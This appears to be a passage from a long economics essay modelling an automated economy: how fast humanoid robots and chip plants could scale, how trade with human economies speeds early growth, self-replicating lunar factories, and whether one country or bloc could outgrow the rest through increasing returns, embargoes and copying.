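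The comparison makes Binder's model look more plausible than it should, because his robots are all in the United States while Denain and Rivière count the world's production. Chinese firms make about 95% of humanoids today. With net exports fixed, American factories would have to build nearly all of the 20 million, starting from an industry that barely exists, in a country where factories take longer to build. But Denain and Rivière don't account for robots building robots, which would speed up production after the first few waves.

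A shortfall of robots might not delay the expansion much. If one robot replaces four full-time workers, as Binder assumes, 3 to 4 million robots could do the work of everyone now employed in US manufacturing. People could also keep doing some jobs while robots were scarce. This is why Binder thinks electricity and materials would be harder to expand than robots, and the estimates for gearboxes are consistent with his view.

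Todd arrived at a far higher figure by assuming that carmakers would switch to making robots. The world builds about 90 million cars a year, weighing 1,500 kilograms each, and a robot weighs about 80 kilograms. If half of that capacity by weight were converted, the industry could make roughly a billion robots a year, perhaps within five years. He calculated that without car factories, growing from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years even if output doubled every year.

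A product's weight is a poor guide to how easily a factory can switch to making it. A billion humanoids would need 2,000 times the present supply of suitable gearboxes, which car plants do not make. One of Todd's readers similarly argued that a robot's many precise joints make it more like a surgical machine than a car. Todd's figure is a fair estimate of how much metal and assembly space the world could spare, but not of how many robots it could finish.

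Wartime production gives a better idea of the possible pace. Replying to Todd, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo recalled that output of combat aircraft rose about tenfold in a year or two early in the Second World War, then roughly doubled every year. He guessed that production of humanoid robots could also grow about tenfold a year at first. The rates that Denain and Rivière collected are lower. At their wartime pace, American factories multiplied their output of fighters by 2.8 each year and their output of tanks by 4.5. Three years of growth at those rates would raise robot production from 54,000 in 2026 to between 1.2 and 4.9 million a year.

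Growth could also be much slower if demand rose only gradually. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts shipments of about 510,000 humanoids in 2030, a tenth or less of what Denain and Rivière consider plausible after a surge in demand. A participant in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* describes a robotics company whose machines already worked well but were still not everywhere six years later. He suggests this was because of the engineering needed to make them reliable, the labour needed to maintain them and thin profit margins. A robot that could do any manual job would earn far more and could maintain other robots, but making a new machine reliable would probably still take longer than a model that assumes no technical problems allows.

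### Whether chips would hold back the first doublings

Several readers of Binder's work suspected that advanced computer chips would run short first. Binder answered that chipmaking needs very little of the economy's capital, so the economy could build far more chip plants than it needed at the time and start them early enough to allow for long construction times.

One reader replied that spending more might not help. Chip plants rely on extremely complex equipment from a few suppliers, and those suppliers would have to expand too. The same reader thought the shortage might come after the fourth doubling rather than the first.

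Binder's argument is convincing for an economy that has been growing steadily for years, because it would already have ordered the plants, but it is less convincing for the first doubling. If a chip plant takes three years to reach full production, all chips during those years have to come from plants that already exist or are under construction. Chips could limit growth in that period even if they are a small share of total cost, just as gearboxes, also a tiny part of the economy, could limit the number of robots.

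Binder's model can't settle this either. It has only 71 industries and groups advanced chips with many other electronic products, so the planner can in effect use a telephone factory to make AI chips.

The number of chips needed depends mostly on how much computing it takes to replace a worker. At Binder's central estimate of 130 workers per eight-chip server, controlling 20 million robots that each do the work of four people would take about 5 million chips, and replacing the whole US workforce of 165 million would take about 10 million. Manufacturers already sell millions of AI chips a year, and owners could move existing chips from other uses, so the first doubling would not require new chip plants.

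At the top of Carlsmith's range, replacing a worker would take a hundred times as much computing, and replacing the US workforce would take about a billion chips. Existing plants could not make nearly that many within a few years. Binder agrees that very inefficient AI systems could slow growth substantially, but he expects the problem to be brief because the computing needed for a given task has been falling quickly.

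Chipmakers could also use older production methods, which do not need the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. These plants are easier to replicate, but their chips use more electricity for the same computing, and electricity is already the slowest part of the expansion.

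## Exchange of goods between an automated economy and human economies

An automated economy could trade with human economies as well as receive investment from them. Trade can raise its growth rate for a time, because the automated economy needs less capital to reproduce itself if it buys the goods that are hardest for it to make. The gain fades as the automated economy outgrows the countries it buys from.

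Binder's estimates don't include this effect, and a search found no published model of a fully automated economy in which the prices of traded goods respond to its growth. The earlier two-good example can still show how trade would work, and research on ordinary countries gives some idea of how prices might respond.

### Comparative advantage

In the two-good example, a unit of capacity can make either 3 units of machinery or 1 unit of energy equipment a year, and a new unit of capacity needs one unit of each. Without trade, the automated economy grows at a rate of 0.75 a year. The example then adds a human economy, where a unit of capacity makes only half a unit of either good a year. The numbers are again invented, so the results are only illustrative.

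The automated economy is better at making both goods, but it still has reason to buy energy equipment from the human economy. To make one unit of this equipment, the automated economy has to give up making 3 machines, while the human economy has to give up only 1. Both sides therefore gain from trade at any price between 1 and 3 machines per unit.

Suppose one unit of energy equipment trades for 2 machines. If the human economy makes one machine fewer and one more unit of energy equipment, it can trade that unit for 2 machines and end up with one extra machine. The automated economy uses two-thirds of a unit of capacity a year to make the 2 machines, whereas making the energy equipment itself would have taken a whole unit. Economists call this comparative advantage. Each side should sell the good it can make by giving up less of the other good than its trading partner would, even if one side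 is better at making both.

### How the price affects growth

Let p be the price of energy equipment in machines. If the automated economy makes only machinery, each unit of its capacity produces 3 machines a year. A new unit of capacity costs 1 machine plus the p machines that pay for imported energy equipment, so the growth rate is

g = 3 / (1 + p).

| Price of energy equipment (machines) | Growth rate | Doubling time |
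|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 a year | 5.5 months |
| 1.5 | 1.2 a year | 6.9 months |
| 2 | 1.0 a year | 8.3 months |
| 2.5 | 0.86 a year | 9.7 months |
| 3 | 0.75 a year | 11 months |

Energy equipment has a price of 1 inside the human economy. An automated economy too small to affect that price would get the whole gain from trade and double its output in half the time. At a price of 3, importing the equipment costs the automated economy as much as making it itself, so it gains nothing from trade.

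If the price rose above 3, the automated economy could sell energy equipment and buy machinery instead. It would then grow at p / (1 + p), which is also more than 0.75. Voluntary trade, like an additional recipe, can't lower the maximum growth rate.

The example makes trade look unusually valuable because energy equipment accounts for three-quarters of the cost of new capacity. More generally, suppose an economy imports a share f of its new capital, measured by what that share would cost to make at home, and pays a fraction q of the home cost. Leaving aside wear and construction delays, its doubling time is then 1 − f(1 − q) times as long as without trade. This is what trade does to a doubling time of 12 months:

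| Share of new capital imported | Import price relative to home cost | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | one half | 11.4 months |
| 25% | one half | 10.5 months |
| 50% | one half | 9.0 months |
| 50% | one fifth | 7.2 months |
| 75% | one third | 6.0 months |

To halve its doubling time, an automated economy would have to import most of its new capital at a large discount. Cheap imports of a few minor goods would shorten the doubling time by only weeks.

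### When the human economy can't sell any more

Suppose the human economy sells energy equipment at a price of 1, but no more than E units a year. An automated economy with K units of capacity at first imports 1.5K units a year, so it reaches the limit when K is two-thirds of E. After that it has to make some energy equipment itself.

Let u be the capacity it uses for machinery. It makes 3u machines and pays E of them for imports. It also makes K − u units of energy equipment and imports another E. New capacity needs equal amounts of the two goods:

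3u − E = (K − u) + E.

This gives u = K/4 + E/2, and capacity grows by

dK/dt = 0.75K + 0.5E.

The first term is the growth of a self-sufficient economy, and the second is the contribution of trade. Trade adds the same amount every year, so it matters less as K grows. After reaching the limit, the economy takes 6.5 months to double, and the next three doublings take 8.2, 9.4 and 10.2 months, approaching the 11 months that a self-sufficient economy takes.

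The economy eventually becomes twice as large as it would have been if trade had stopped at the limit, so it stays one doubling, or 11 months, ahead.

Trade would also save the automated economy time before it reaches the limit. Suppose the human economy starts with 1,000 times the automated economy's capacity and uses a fifth of its own capacity to make energy equipment for export. The automated economy then reaches the limit after 2.8 years, when its capacity is about 7% of the human economy's. Without trade, that growth would have taken 5.6 years. Including the time gained after the limit, trade puts the automated economy about 3.7 years ahead permanently.

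Ordinary growth in the human economy would hardly change this. If human exports grew by 3% a year after the limit, the automated economy would end up about 2% larger than if they stayed constant.

It is generous to assume that the price stays at 1. If many automated firms competed for the same E units, they would bid up the price until it reached 3, the cost of making the equipment themselves. Until then, every firm would still prefer to import, so the automated economy would add exactly E units of capacity a year. It would take 8 months to double after reaching the limit, and 11 months for each doubling after that. Its lead from trade beyond the limit would be 3 months instead of 11.

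From then on, the human economy would receive the whole gain, selling the same amount of energy equipment for three times as many machines. A single government buying for the entire automated economy might keep the price lower, although human governments could respond by taxing or restricting exports.

### Imports that the automated economy can't make

In the example, the automated economy can always make energy equipment at home. Other imports, such as a mineral found only abroad or an approval that only a person can legally give, might have no substitute. The automated economy could not then be self-sufficient, and the growth of these imports would eventually determine its growth.

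How soon this happens depends mostly on how well the economy can make do with less of the import. Suppose it combines X units of its own goods with M units of imports to make new capital according to a Cobb–Douglas formula, the type of formula used earlier for capital and labour:

new capital per year = c × X^0.95 × M^0.05,

where c is a constant. Imports then always account for 5% of spending on new capital. If the economy's own output is proportional to its capital K, and it would initially grow at 0.75 a year, its growth rate becomes

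g = 0.75 × R^(−0.05),

where R is the number of times larger the ratio of capital to imports has become. When R is 1,000, growth has fallen by a factor of only 1.4, to 0.53 a year. With constant imports, the economy takes 11 years to grow a thousandfold, compared with 9.2 years at a steady 0.75.

The next table compares this case with two others. In the last row, imports also start at 5% of spending, but the elasticity of substitution between imports and the economy's own goods is 0.5 instead of 1, and the economy pays the market price for its imports.

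| Role of irreplaceable imports | Growth rate at the start | After R reaches 10 | After R reaches 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of spending, elasticity 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| 20% of spending, elasticity 1 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| 5% of spending at first, elasticity 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.01 |

If the elasticity is 0.5 and imports do not increase, the economy can never add more than 20 times as much capital a year as it did at the start, so its growth cannot stay exponential.

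In all three cases, growth eventually falls to the rate at which the human economy increases its exports of the irreplaceable good. If that rate is 3% a year, growth in the last row slows to it once the ratio of capital to imports has risen about 400-fold. With an elasticity of 1 and a 5% share, the ratio would have to rise about 10^28-fold, and the automated economy would run out of room on Earth long before that.

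A small share of irreplaceable imports could be almost harmless or could stop rapid growth after eight or nine doublings, depending on the elasticity of substitution. No one has measured this elasticity for an automated economy's imports. The estimates cited earlier for capital and labour, 0.45 to 0.87, suggest that assuming an elasticity of 1 may be too optimistic if the import is human work.

But with an elasticity of 1 and constant imports, a thousandfold expansion would make each unit of the import a thousand times more expensive in terms of the automated economy's own goods. That price would give suppliers a strong incentive to produce more, and engineers to find alternatives or design machines that need less of the import.

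### What trade theory predicts

*Growth and Interdependence* (Ventura, 1997) studies how trade affects countries that build up capital quickly. It combines a theory of trade with Ramsey's model of saving to explain, among other things, why a few export-oriented East Asian economies could grow at unprecedented rates.

A country that accumulates capital faster than it gains workers normally runs into diminishing returns. *A Global View of Economic Growth* (Ventura 2005) explains that a trading country can avoid them by shifting into industries that use a lot of capital and few workers, exporting their products and importing goods that take more labour to make. Each industry keeps the same ratio of machines to workers, so the return on capital falls only to the extent that the country's growth makes capital more abundant worldwide.

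Suppose capital receives one third of income, as in the earlier formula. If a closed economy doubles its capital with a fixed workforce, the return on capital falls by 37%. If the economy instead trades freely and owns 1% of the world's capital, the return falls by less than 1%. If it owns 10%, the return falls by 6%.

A fully automated economy would not need trade for this purpose, because it could build robots to go with its machines. Trade matters more for a country that had automated only some industries. It could expand those industries, sell their output abroad and import goods that still took human labour. Trade could therefore allow fast growth before automation was complete, provided the remaining human tasks produced things that could be imported. It would help little with tasks that have to be done locally, such as repairing buildings.

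If a country has far more capital per worker than even its most capital-intensive industries use, changing industries no longer keeps the return on capital from falling. Ventura notes that, in the real world, wages differ too much between countries for trade to have equalised what workers and capital earn. Bajona and Kehoe (2006) show that, in a model of this kind, countries with different amounts of capital may converge or diverge, depending on how easily one traded good can replace another.

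*The World Income Distribution* (Acemoglu and Ventura, 2002) comes closer to the case of an automated economy. In its basic model, each country's output is proportional to its capital (Y = aK), so nothing in production itself slows growth. Each country makes its own varieties of goods, which other countries want but can't make. A country that accumulates capital faster than the rest has to sell more of its varieties, which lowers their price. This worsens its terms of trade (the amount of imports it gets for one unit of exports) and reduces the return on its capital. It also raises demand for other countries' goods, which encourages investment there.

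As a result, all the countries in the model eventually grow at the same rate, however much their savings rates differ. Even a small amount of trade is enough to cause this.

The evidence for falling export prices comes from ordinary countries between 1965 and 1985. Growth and terms of trade show no clear relationship in the raw data, because countries also grow when their products improve, which can raise export prices. Acemoglu and Ventura therefore used only the growth they could predict from a country's initial income. Countries that start poor for their level of education and institutions tend to accumulate capital faster, and the method assumes that initial income affects export prices only through growth. By this measure, when a country grows one percentage point faster, its terms of trade worsen by about 0.6 percentage points.

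If that relationship held for an economy growing at 0.7 a year in a world growing at 0.03, its exports would lose about a third of their value relative to imports every year. That growth gap is far larger than any in the data, which cover differences of a few percentage points.

Even so, growth would slow gradually. The estimate implies an elasticity of export demand of about 2.6, so a country that cut its export prices by 59% could sell ten times as much and earn about four times the revenue. With exports at 30% of output, the figure Acemoglu and Ventura use for rich countries, a thousandfold rise in a country's capital relative to world output would reduce the return on capital by a factor of 2.2. For the return to fall from 75% a year to 5%, capital would have to grow more than ten billionfold relative to world output.

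The calculation stops being valid well before that, because the model treats each country as a negligible part of the world. An automated economy that had grown a thousandfold might be larger than all the others combined, and its growth would then largely determine the world's growth rate. The model also assumes that the other countries can keep adding capital without diminishing returns, but human economies with a fixed number of workers could not speed up as much in response to better prices.

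The countries in Acemoglu and Ventura's model can't replace their imports with domestic goods. Acemoglu and Ventura note that the slowdown disappears if trade shrinks to nothing or if foreign and domestic goods become perfect substitutes. An automated economy that could make everything it needed would stop importing a good once it became too expensive, so its growth would never fall below the rate it could reach without trade. Their result therefore applies better to imports that can't be replaced than to trade in general.

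### Lunar factories that import their electronics

Engineers considered which imports a factory could make for itself when they designed factories for the Moon, where every import has to arrive by rocket. *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), part of a 1980 NASA study, describes a 100-ton "seed" factory that would mine and refine lunar soil, make parts and assemble them into a copy of itself within a year.

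The study assumed the one-year copying time, so that figure does not independently confirm Binder's doubling time. Based on this assumption, the study estimated that the seed would need 63 to 146 tons of equipment and 0.5 to 11.5 megawatts of power. The equipment range includes the intended 100 tons, but the study describes both ranges as crude estimates.

The study also shows how much faster the number of seeds grows when new equipment is put to use early. If each seed builds its copy alone, and the copy does nothing until it is complete, there are 512 seeds after ten years, the first of which is spent setting up. If all the seeds work together on one copy at a time, so that each finished copy can help build the next, there are about 12,400. The number then grows by a factor of 2.7 a year instead of 2, so it doubles every 0.69 years.

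To copy itself without imports, a factory has to make all its own parts and the tools needed to make them, which engineers call closure. Earlier studies of space manufacturing found that a factory could make 90 to 96% of what it needed. The rest was "vitamin parts" such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light but hard to make. Those factories made other products, so the studies are only indirect evidence about a factory that copies itself.

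*Self Replicating Lunar Factory* measures dependence on imports by their share of the total mass of inputs, called the Tukey ratio. Measuring by mass makes sense when most of the cost is rocket fuel. On Earth, where freight is cheap, the imports' share of total cost matters more. A kilogram of microchips costs far more than a kilogram of steel, so a factory that is 96% self-sufficient by weight might spend much more than 4% of its input costs on imports.

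When a factory has no substitute for its imported vitamin parts, their supply limits how much it can grow each year. If 4% of the factory's mass has to come from outside and suppliers can deliver 10 tons a year, it can add at most 250 tons a year, however large it becomes. If the imported share is 10%, it can add at most 100 tons a year.

In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) propose importing electronics at first and making them later. They argue that a nearly self-sufficient factory is far easier to build than a fully self-sufficient one, because chipmaking needs heavy, complex equipment. But imports grow exponentially with the industry, and within a few decades even the tiny chips would cost too much to launch.

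The equipment list for the first shipment, which Tolley reproduces in an essay on the website Centauri Dreams, shows how quickly this would happen. Electronics make up about 0.4 tonnes of the 7.7-tonne shipment, or 5%. If the industry doubled every year and kept importing that share, its next doubling would require about 400 tonnes of electronics after ten years and about 400,000 tonnes after twenty.

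In the plan, imports become simpler with each generation of equipment:

| Generation | Electronics |
|---|---|
| 1 | Earth sends complete machines |
| 2 | Earth sends finished electronics boxes |
| 3 | The Moon makes circuit boards and simple components, Earth sends chips |
| 4 | The Moon builds lithography machines |
| 5 | The Moon makes its own chips |
| 6 | The Moon makes everything |

Each generation of equipment lasts about two years, according to Tolley, so the factory on the Moon would begin making chips within about a decade. The second generation would be cruder than the first because the factory would have to build it from poor materials. Metzger and colleagues accept this because it keeps the first shipment small.

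In one version of the plan, Earth sends the Moon 12 tonnes of equipment over about 20 years, and the Moon ends up with 156 tonnes and 60 humanoid robots. In another, with faster manufacturing, 41 tonnes of imports lead to as much as 40,000 tonnes and 100,000 robots. Output can therefore increase much more than imports, though the faster manufacturing explains much of the difference. *Automated Space Manufacturing Facility* (1982), another chapter of the NASA study, likewise proposes a factory that grows while its imports of materials decline.

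Metzger and colleagues call their assessment very rough. It omits the cost of developing the technology and of controlling the first robots from Earth, and it depends on robots becoming able to build lithography machines as easily as people do. But the order of the steps would also suit an automated economy on Earth, which could import the goods that are hardest to make while it was small and put off building the industries that make them until it was large enough to need those industries.

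*Are self replicating machines feasible* calls nearly 100% closure the most critical issue for self-replication, which is right for a machine that has to copy itself without outside supplies. An economy that can trade needs full closure only when its imports become too expensive or scarce, or when someone cuts them off.

### What would be worth buying

An automated economy would gain most by importing goods that were cheap abroad but took a lot of its own capital to make. Energy would be an obvious import if the economy gave up fossil fuels, since solar power has a much longer payback time than machinery. By Binder's figures, importing all its energy could at most cut the doubling time of a solar-powered economy with no human staff costs from 17 months to five and a half.

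The real gain would be smaller, because people need most of the energy they produce and would charge for the rest. An automated economy that burned fossil fuels at present extraction costs would also have less reason to import electricity, since its own power stations would have a short payback time.

Advanced chips would be worth importing even at a high price, because they make up a small share of capital. Suppose chips account for 1% of the cost of new capital and a foreign supplier charges ten times what they would cost to make at home. The total cost of new capital rises by 9%, which lengthens a 12-month doubling time to about 13 months. That would be far better than waiting three years for new chip plants.

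The supplier could therefore charge a great deal during those three years. A company such as ASML, which makes lithography machines, might ask for a share in the automated economy instead of money. Once the automated economy had its own chip plants and the machines to equip them, the supplier would lose most of its bargaining power.

Human economies can also sell things that already exist, such as land, mineral deposits and working power stations. Buying a power station gives an automated economy electricity at once, whereas a new one might take years to build. But the seller then needs another source of electricity, so such purchases add to the automated economy's capacity without adding to the world's.

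The automated economy could pay for its imports by selling AI services before it had many factories. In the central case of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, a server that did the work of 130 people would bring in $9.1 million a year if buyers paid the full wage for that work, more than 20 times the server's cost. Each dollar of capital would then buy far more imports than in the two-good example, as long as human economies had enough to sell.

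That price could not last. Enough servers to match the entire US workforce would cost about $540 billion, and buyers would also need robots for physical work. Competition between AI companies could lower prices much sooner. AI services could pay for many early imports, but they would earn less per server as supply grew. The services would also help buyers automate their own production.

Human labour would be most valuable at the beginning. Forethought expects AI to take over mental work before physical work, so an early automated economy might hire people to install machines and do jobs its robots could not yet do. Once there were enough robots, most human manual work would be worth far less than today's wages.

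An automated economy would still need people for any tasks that machines could not learn or that the law reserved for people. Trade could postpone a shortage of workers for those tasks. Suppose one task in 20 needed a person, so that a country ran out of workers after growing twentyfold. If the country had a twentieth of the world's workers and could hire all the others, its output could grow another twentyfold, or a little over four more doublings. People abroad would have to learn the tasks and either do them remotely or move to where the work was.

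## Trading blocs, embargoes and the spread of technology

An embargo, a blockade or its own government's policy could cut an automated economy off from much of the world. It would then lose the imports that speed up its early doublings. If large economies grow faster than small ones, it would also grow more slowly in the long run and fall further behind every year. Otherwise, it would fall behind once and then keep pace.

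### When size makes no difference

The Y = aK model has constant returns to scale, so an economy's growth rate does not depend on its size. Suppose countries with 25% of world output stop trading with the rest, and both blocs are fully automated and double their output every year. After five years, each bloc produces 32 times as much as it did at the start, and the smaller one still produces 25% of the total.

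An early start would matter more than size. Binder points out that when output doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. If the smaller bloc automated two years before the larger one, it would end up with 57% of world output.

In Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Denmark's maximum growth rate is 0.53 a year and that of the United States is 0.54. The calculation assumes constant returns, which excludes any disadvantage of being small, so the similar rates don't show that small countries could keep up. Danish factories also depend on imported machines and parts. An isolated Denmark would first have to build the industries that make them, and some, such as advanced chipmaking, need plants that may be too large for one small country.

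### When large economies grow faster

An economy has increasing returns to scale if doubling all its inputs more than doubles its output. Technology is the main reason to expect this. Designing a better machine tool takes the same work whether ten factories use it or ten thousand, so a larger economy can support more research. It also gains production experience faster.

Tom Davidson considers what this would mean for rival countries in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He illustrates it with the equation

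Y = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is output at the start and k is a constant. In such an economy the growth rate is kY, so it doubles whenever output doubles. The first doubling takes 1/(2kY₀), and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Output would become infinite at time 1/(kY₀), which is impossible, so the equation can describe only a limited period.

The first doubling takes longer for an economy that starts smaller. If a united world would double its output in one year, a bloc with 75% of world output would take 1.33 years and a bloc with 25% would take four years. The table shows each bloc's output after the two stop trading, with world output at the start set to 1.

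| Years after the split | Larger bloc | Smaller bloc | Smaller bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 25% |
| 1.33 | 1.5 | 0.30 | 17% |
| 2 | 3 | 0.33 | 10% |
| 2.33 | 6 | 0.35 | 6% |
| 2.5 | 12 | 0.36 | 3% |

The split also reduces the larger bloc's output. A united world would have tripled its output after 1.33 years, and the larger bloc's 75% share would have been 2.25 times the world's initial output instead of 1.5 times.

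Davidson's equation assumes very strong increasing returns. More generally, if the growth rate doubles with every n doublings of output, a bloc with a share b of world output takes b^(−1/n) times as long to double its output as a united world would.

| Doublings of output needed to double the growth rate | Bloc with 25% | Bloc with 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Davidson's equation) | 4.0 times as long | 1.33 times |
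| 3 | 1.6 times | 1.10 times |
| 5 | 1.3 times | 1.06 times |
| Growth rate never rises (constant returns) | Same time | Same time |

The learning curves described earlier suggest a value of about three for the whole economy. A bloc with a quarter of world output would then take about 19 months to double its output instead of 12, a much smaller handicap than in Davidson's illustration.

With weaker returns, the larger bloc still pulls away eventually, but only after growing far more. To reach 99% of world output, it has to grow about 50-fold under Davidson's equation and about 550-fold if n is three. At today's energy use per unit of output, even covering all the world's land with the lightest solar film Binder designed could not power a 550-fold expansion. The larger bloc might therefore reach the Earth's limits before it reached 99% of world output.

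Forethought attributes the acceleration mostly to a new feedback loop, in which output is invested in more machine labour, which produces more output. On its own, this loop gives a constant growth rate, as in the Y = aK model. Growth speeds up only if technology also improves, so a bloc's size affects the acceleration only to the extent that larger blocs improve their technology faster.

### Why economies have grown together so far

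In *Dreams of Autarky*, Hanson (2001) argued that people tend to expect too much self-sufficiency when they imagine the future. Innovations in each part of the world depend on advances elsewhere, so the world's economies grow together. In the past, small isolated regions grew more slowly than large connected ones. Hanson therefore doubted that one country or company could suddenly outgrow everyone else. To do so, it would need a very powerful technology that it could advance without relying on anything from outside, and he saw no example of one.

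Research on trade supports part of his argument. Hsieh, Klenow and Nath studied the United States and Canada before and after their 1988 free trade agreement. They concluded that freer trade speeds the flow of technology between countries, according to the Becker Friedman Institute. Buera and Oberfield (2020) give a possible reason. In their model, producers develop new methods by combining their own ideas with what they learn from other producers, and trade changes whom they learn from.

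This evidence comes from economies that were short of workers and so needed new ideas to keep growing. An automated economy could double many times with existing methods. A large country could also divide labour within its borders, with AI systems learning every speciality. Hanson's argument therefore applies more strongly to a small group than to a bloc that already contains most of the world's industries. It also applies well to the first years of automation, when no country would yet have all the industries it needed.

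### Could one country outgrow the rest?

The United States produces about 25% of world output. If the United States stopped trading and increasing returns were strong, the other countries could form a bloc three times as large and outgrow it. Forethought concludes that a country or bloc could outgrow the rest on its own only if it began with more than half of world output.

The United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce just over half of world output. A single country might also reach that share by leading in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from about 1% to 8%. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would have 73% of world output. A similar rise would take China from 20% to two-thirds.

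The comparison with Britain is weak, because Britain's rise took four centuries and left it with far less than half of world GDP. GDP is also a poor measure of which bloc could expand faster. Much of the allies' GDP comes from services, while an automated economy would need mostly construction, machinery and metals. China is the world's largest manufacturer, so the allies might not have a majority of these industries.

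If growth keeps accelerating, a modest lead can become much larger. At 3% growth, a country whose economy is 50% larger than its rival's is about 14 years ahead. If both follow the same accelerating path, the leader stays 14 years ahead. But once both economies are doubling every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, and the leader's economy is 128 times as large as its rival's.

Members of a bloc might hesitate to outgrow the others, because they could later be outgrown themselves. If 51 of 100 equal members outgrew the other 49, 26 of those 51 could later outgrow the remaining 25. Forethought thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and a single country's government could prevent part of its economy from breaking away.

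The lead might also be temporary. Once the leader reached the limits of technology and stopped growing, the others would catch up, unless it had used its lead to claim most of the energy and materials in space.

### Sudden and gradual decoupling

No country today can make everything a growing economy needs. Chipmaking is the clearest example because its essential steps take place in many countries. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows about lithography before it could make more advanced chips.

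Forethought supposes that a sudden end to trade would cut every country's output to a third. A country with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and could then outgrow the rest. Isolation is much easier to bear for a very fast economy because it recovers sooner. Regaining the lost output takes 1.6 doublings, which is 19 months if output doubles every year and 11 days if it doubles every week.

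The argument depends on the losses being equal. Suppose a country with 60% of world output lost two-thirds of its production while the others lost one-third. Its share would fall to 43%, and the others could then outgrow it. Large economies usually depend less on trade than small ones. But the outcome would also depend on who controlled the products that are hardest to replace, such as the lithography machines made by the Dutch company ASML.

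Forethought considers gradual decoupling more plausible. A country could replace its imports one at a time, so that its growth slowed but its output never fell. Waiting reduces the loss from ending trade. In the earlier two-good example, ending trade cuts the automated economy's growth rate from 1.5 to 0.75 a year if it has just bought all the cheap energy equipment that human economies can sell. Three doublings later, ending trade cuts the rate only from 0.84 to 0.75, which lengthens the doubling time from about 10 months to 11.

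A country in a strong position might be able to negotiate terms that let it keep pulling ahead just by threatening to stop trading. To do this, its government would have to control the trade of all its companies, which would otherwise make their own deals.

Embargoes on a few products mainly delay the start of rapid growth. Suppose a country had no AI chips and needed three years to build its own chip industry. If it could not grow at all during that time, while others doubled every year, it would end up an eighth of the size it would otherwise have reached. With constant returns, it would then double as fast as everyone else. The real loss would probably be smaller, since most countries already have some chips and could make others by older methods.

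The United States and some of its partners already restrict sales of advanced AI chips to certain countries. Binder notes that in 2026 the US government also temporarily placed export controls on an AI model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, days after its release. A country without good AI could not automate its factories even if it had all the machinery, so controls on models could cause as much delay as controls on chips.

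### Copying

A large country could lose the advantage of its size if smaller countries copy new technology. If every country could use new technology as soon as anyone invented it, a small country would improve its methods as fast as a large one. Forethought finds this the most convincing objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the rest.

Followers only have to reproduce the discoveries that the leader has to make. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades partly by adopting existing technology. More recently, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. Even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, which included a graph of how performance rose with the amount of computing used, made similar systems easier to build. Buyers of robots and chips can also take them apart to learn how they work.

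Companies would also have a strong reason to sell to foreign customers. A sale benefits both the seller and the buyer, but the buyer's country also learns how the product works, which reduces the technological lead of the seller's country. The seller does not bear the cost of that loss. To protect the lead, a government would have to block many sales that would make its country richer.

The United States has in the past accepted the opposite trade-off. Huang, Kleinman and colleagues (2025) estimate that falling trade barriers between 1960 and 2020 reduced its share of world GDP but made Americans better off, as did productivity growth in Japan and China. Chicago Booth Review adds that less innovative countries capture a large share of the benefits of innovation, which weakens the incentive for countries like the United States to invest in research.

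For these reasons, Forethought thinks one country would outgrow the rest only through a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. A small group that had seized power might make that effort, and so might an alliance of democracies that wanted to outgrow authoritarian rivals.

### Why the factories might be abroad

Forethought expects most manufacturing to happen outside the United States even if the country leads in AI. AI is most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are in other countries. For example, American AI could direct German workers in existing German factories to build robots. Those robots would then build the next generation in Germany, so production would stay spread around the world.

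An American ban on such services would cost AI companies much of their revenue and could send their customers to Chinese competitors. If several AI companies competed for German business, German manufacturers might keep most of the profit. An AI company with no competitors could charge far more, and American owners might eventually buy the factories. Germany could still tax what the factories produced on its territory.

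This would give many countries a part in the early growth of the automated economy. Companies there would also handle the new machines every day, which would make the technology very hard to keep secret.

### How much a delay in copying matters

Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed with Davidson about copying. He argued that if AI made one country's progress 100 times faster, human engineers abroad would still need the usual months or years to take a product apart and learn to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. He also argued that leaks would become rarer, because AI systems would do the secret work and few people would know the details.

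A simple model shows when such a delay matters. Suppose the leader's growth rate g doubles with every three doublings of its output, and a follower always uses the technology the leader had L years ago. In this model 1/g falls by one-third of a year every year, so it is larger for the follower by L/3. Multiplying by 0.693 gives

follower's doubling time = leader's doubling time + 0.231 × L.

| Leader's doubling time | Follower six months behind | Follower two years behind |
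|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 13.4 months | 17.5 months |
| 3 months | 4.4 months | 8.5 months |
| 1 month | 2.4 months | 6.5 months |

Getting new technology six months late barely slows a follower while the leader's output doubles every year, but once the leader's output doubles every month, the follower takes more than twice as long as the leader to double its own.

Davidson replied that AI should speed up copying as much as invention, because the copier starts with more clues. If so, the delay would shrink as growth accelerated, and followers would stay close behind. But followers would need good AI of their own, and Kokotajlo thought most of them would not have it in time. In his scenario for rapid AI progress, systems six months behind the leader speed up research only about a hundredth as much.

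Davidson accepted that copying might then be too slow for a while. He expected the gap to close once software improvements ran out, which would leave followers years to catch up if industry was still growing. That seems right if doubling takes about a year, as estimates based on existing production methods imply. Kokotajlo's argument is much stronger if factories soon double every month.

### A small country that trades its way ahead

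Kokotajlo argued that even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world if nobody attacked or blockaded it. He was confident that an AI lead of several years would be enough, and he thought a lead of a few months might be.

The country would not need to isolate itself. It could sell software, medicines and films and spend the income on labour and raw materials for new kinds of factories. Once these factories could quickly build more of themselves without outside supplies, the country would no longer need the income. His example was Israel with a six-month lead, although he conceded that the United States would soon catch up if it had more than ten times Israel's computing power.

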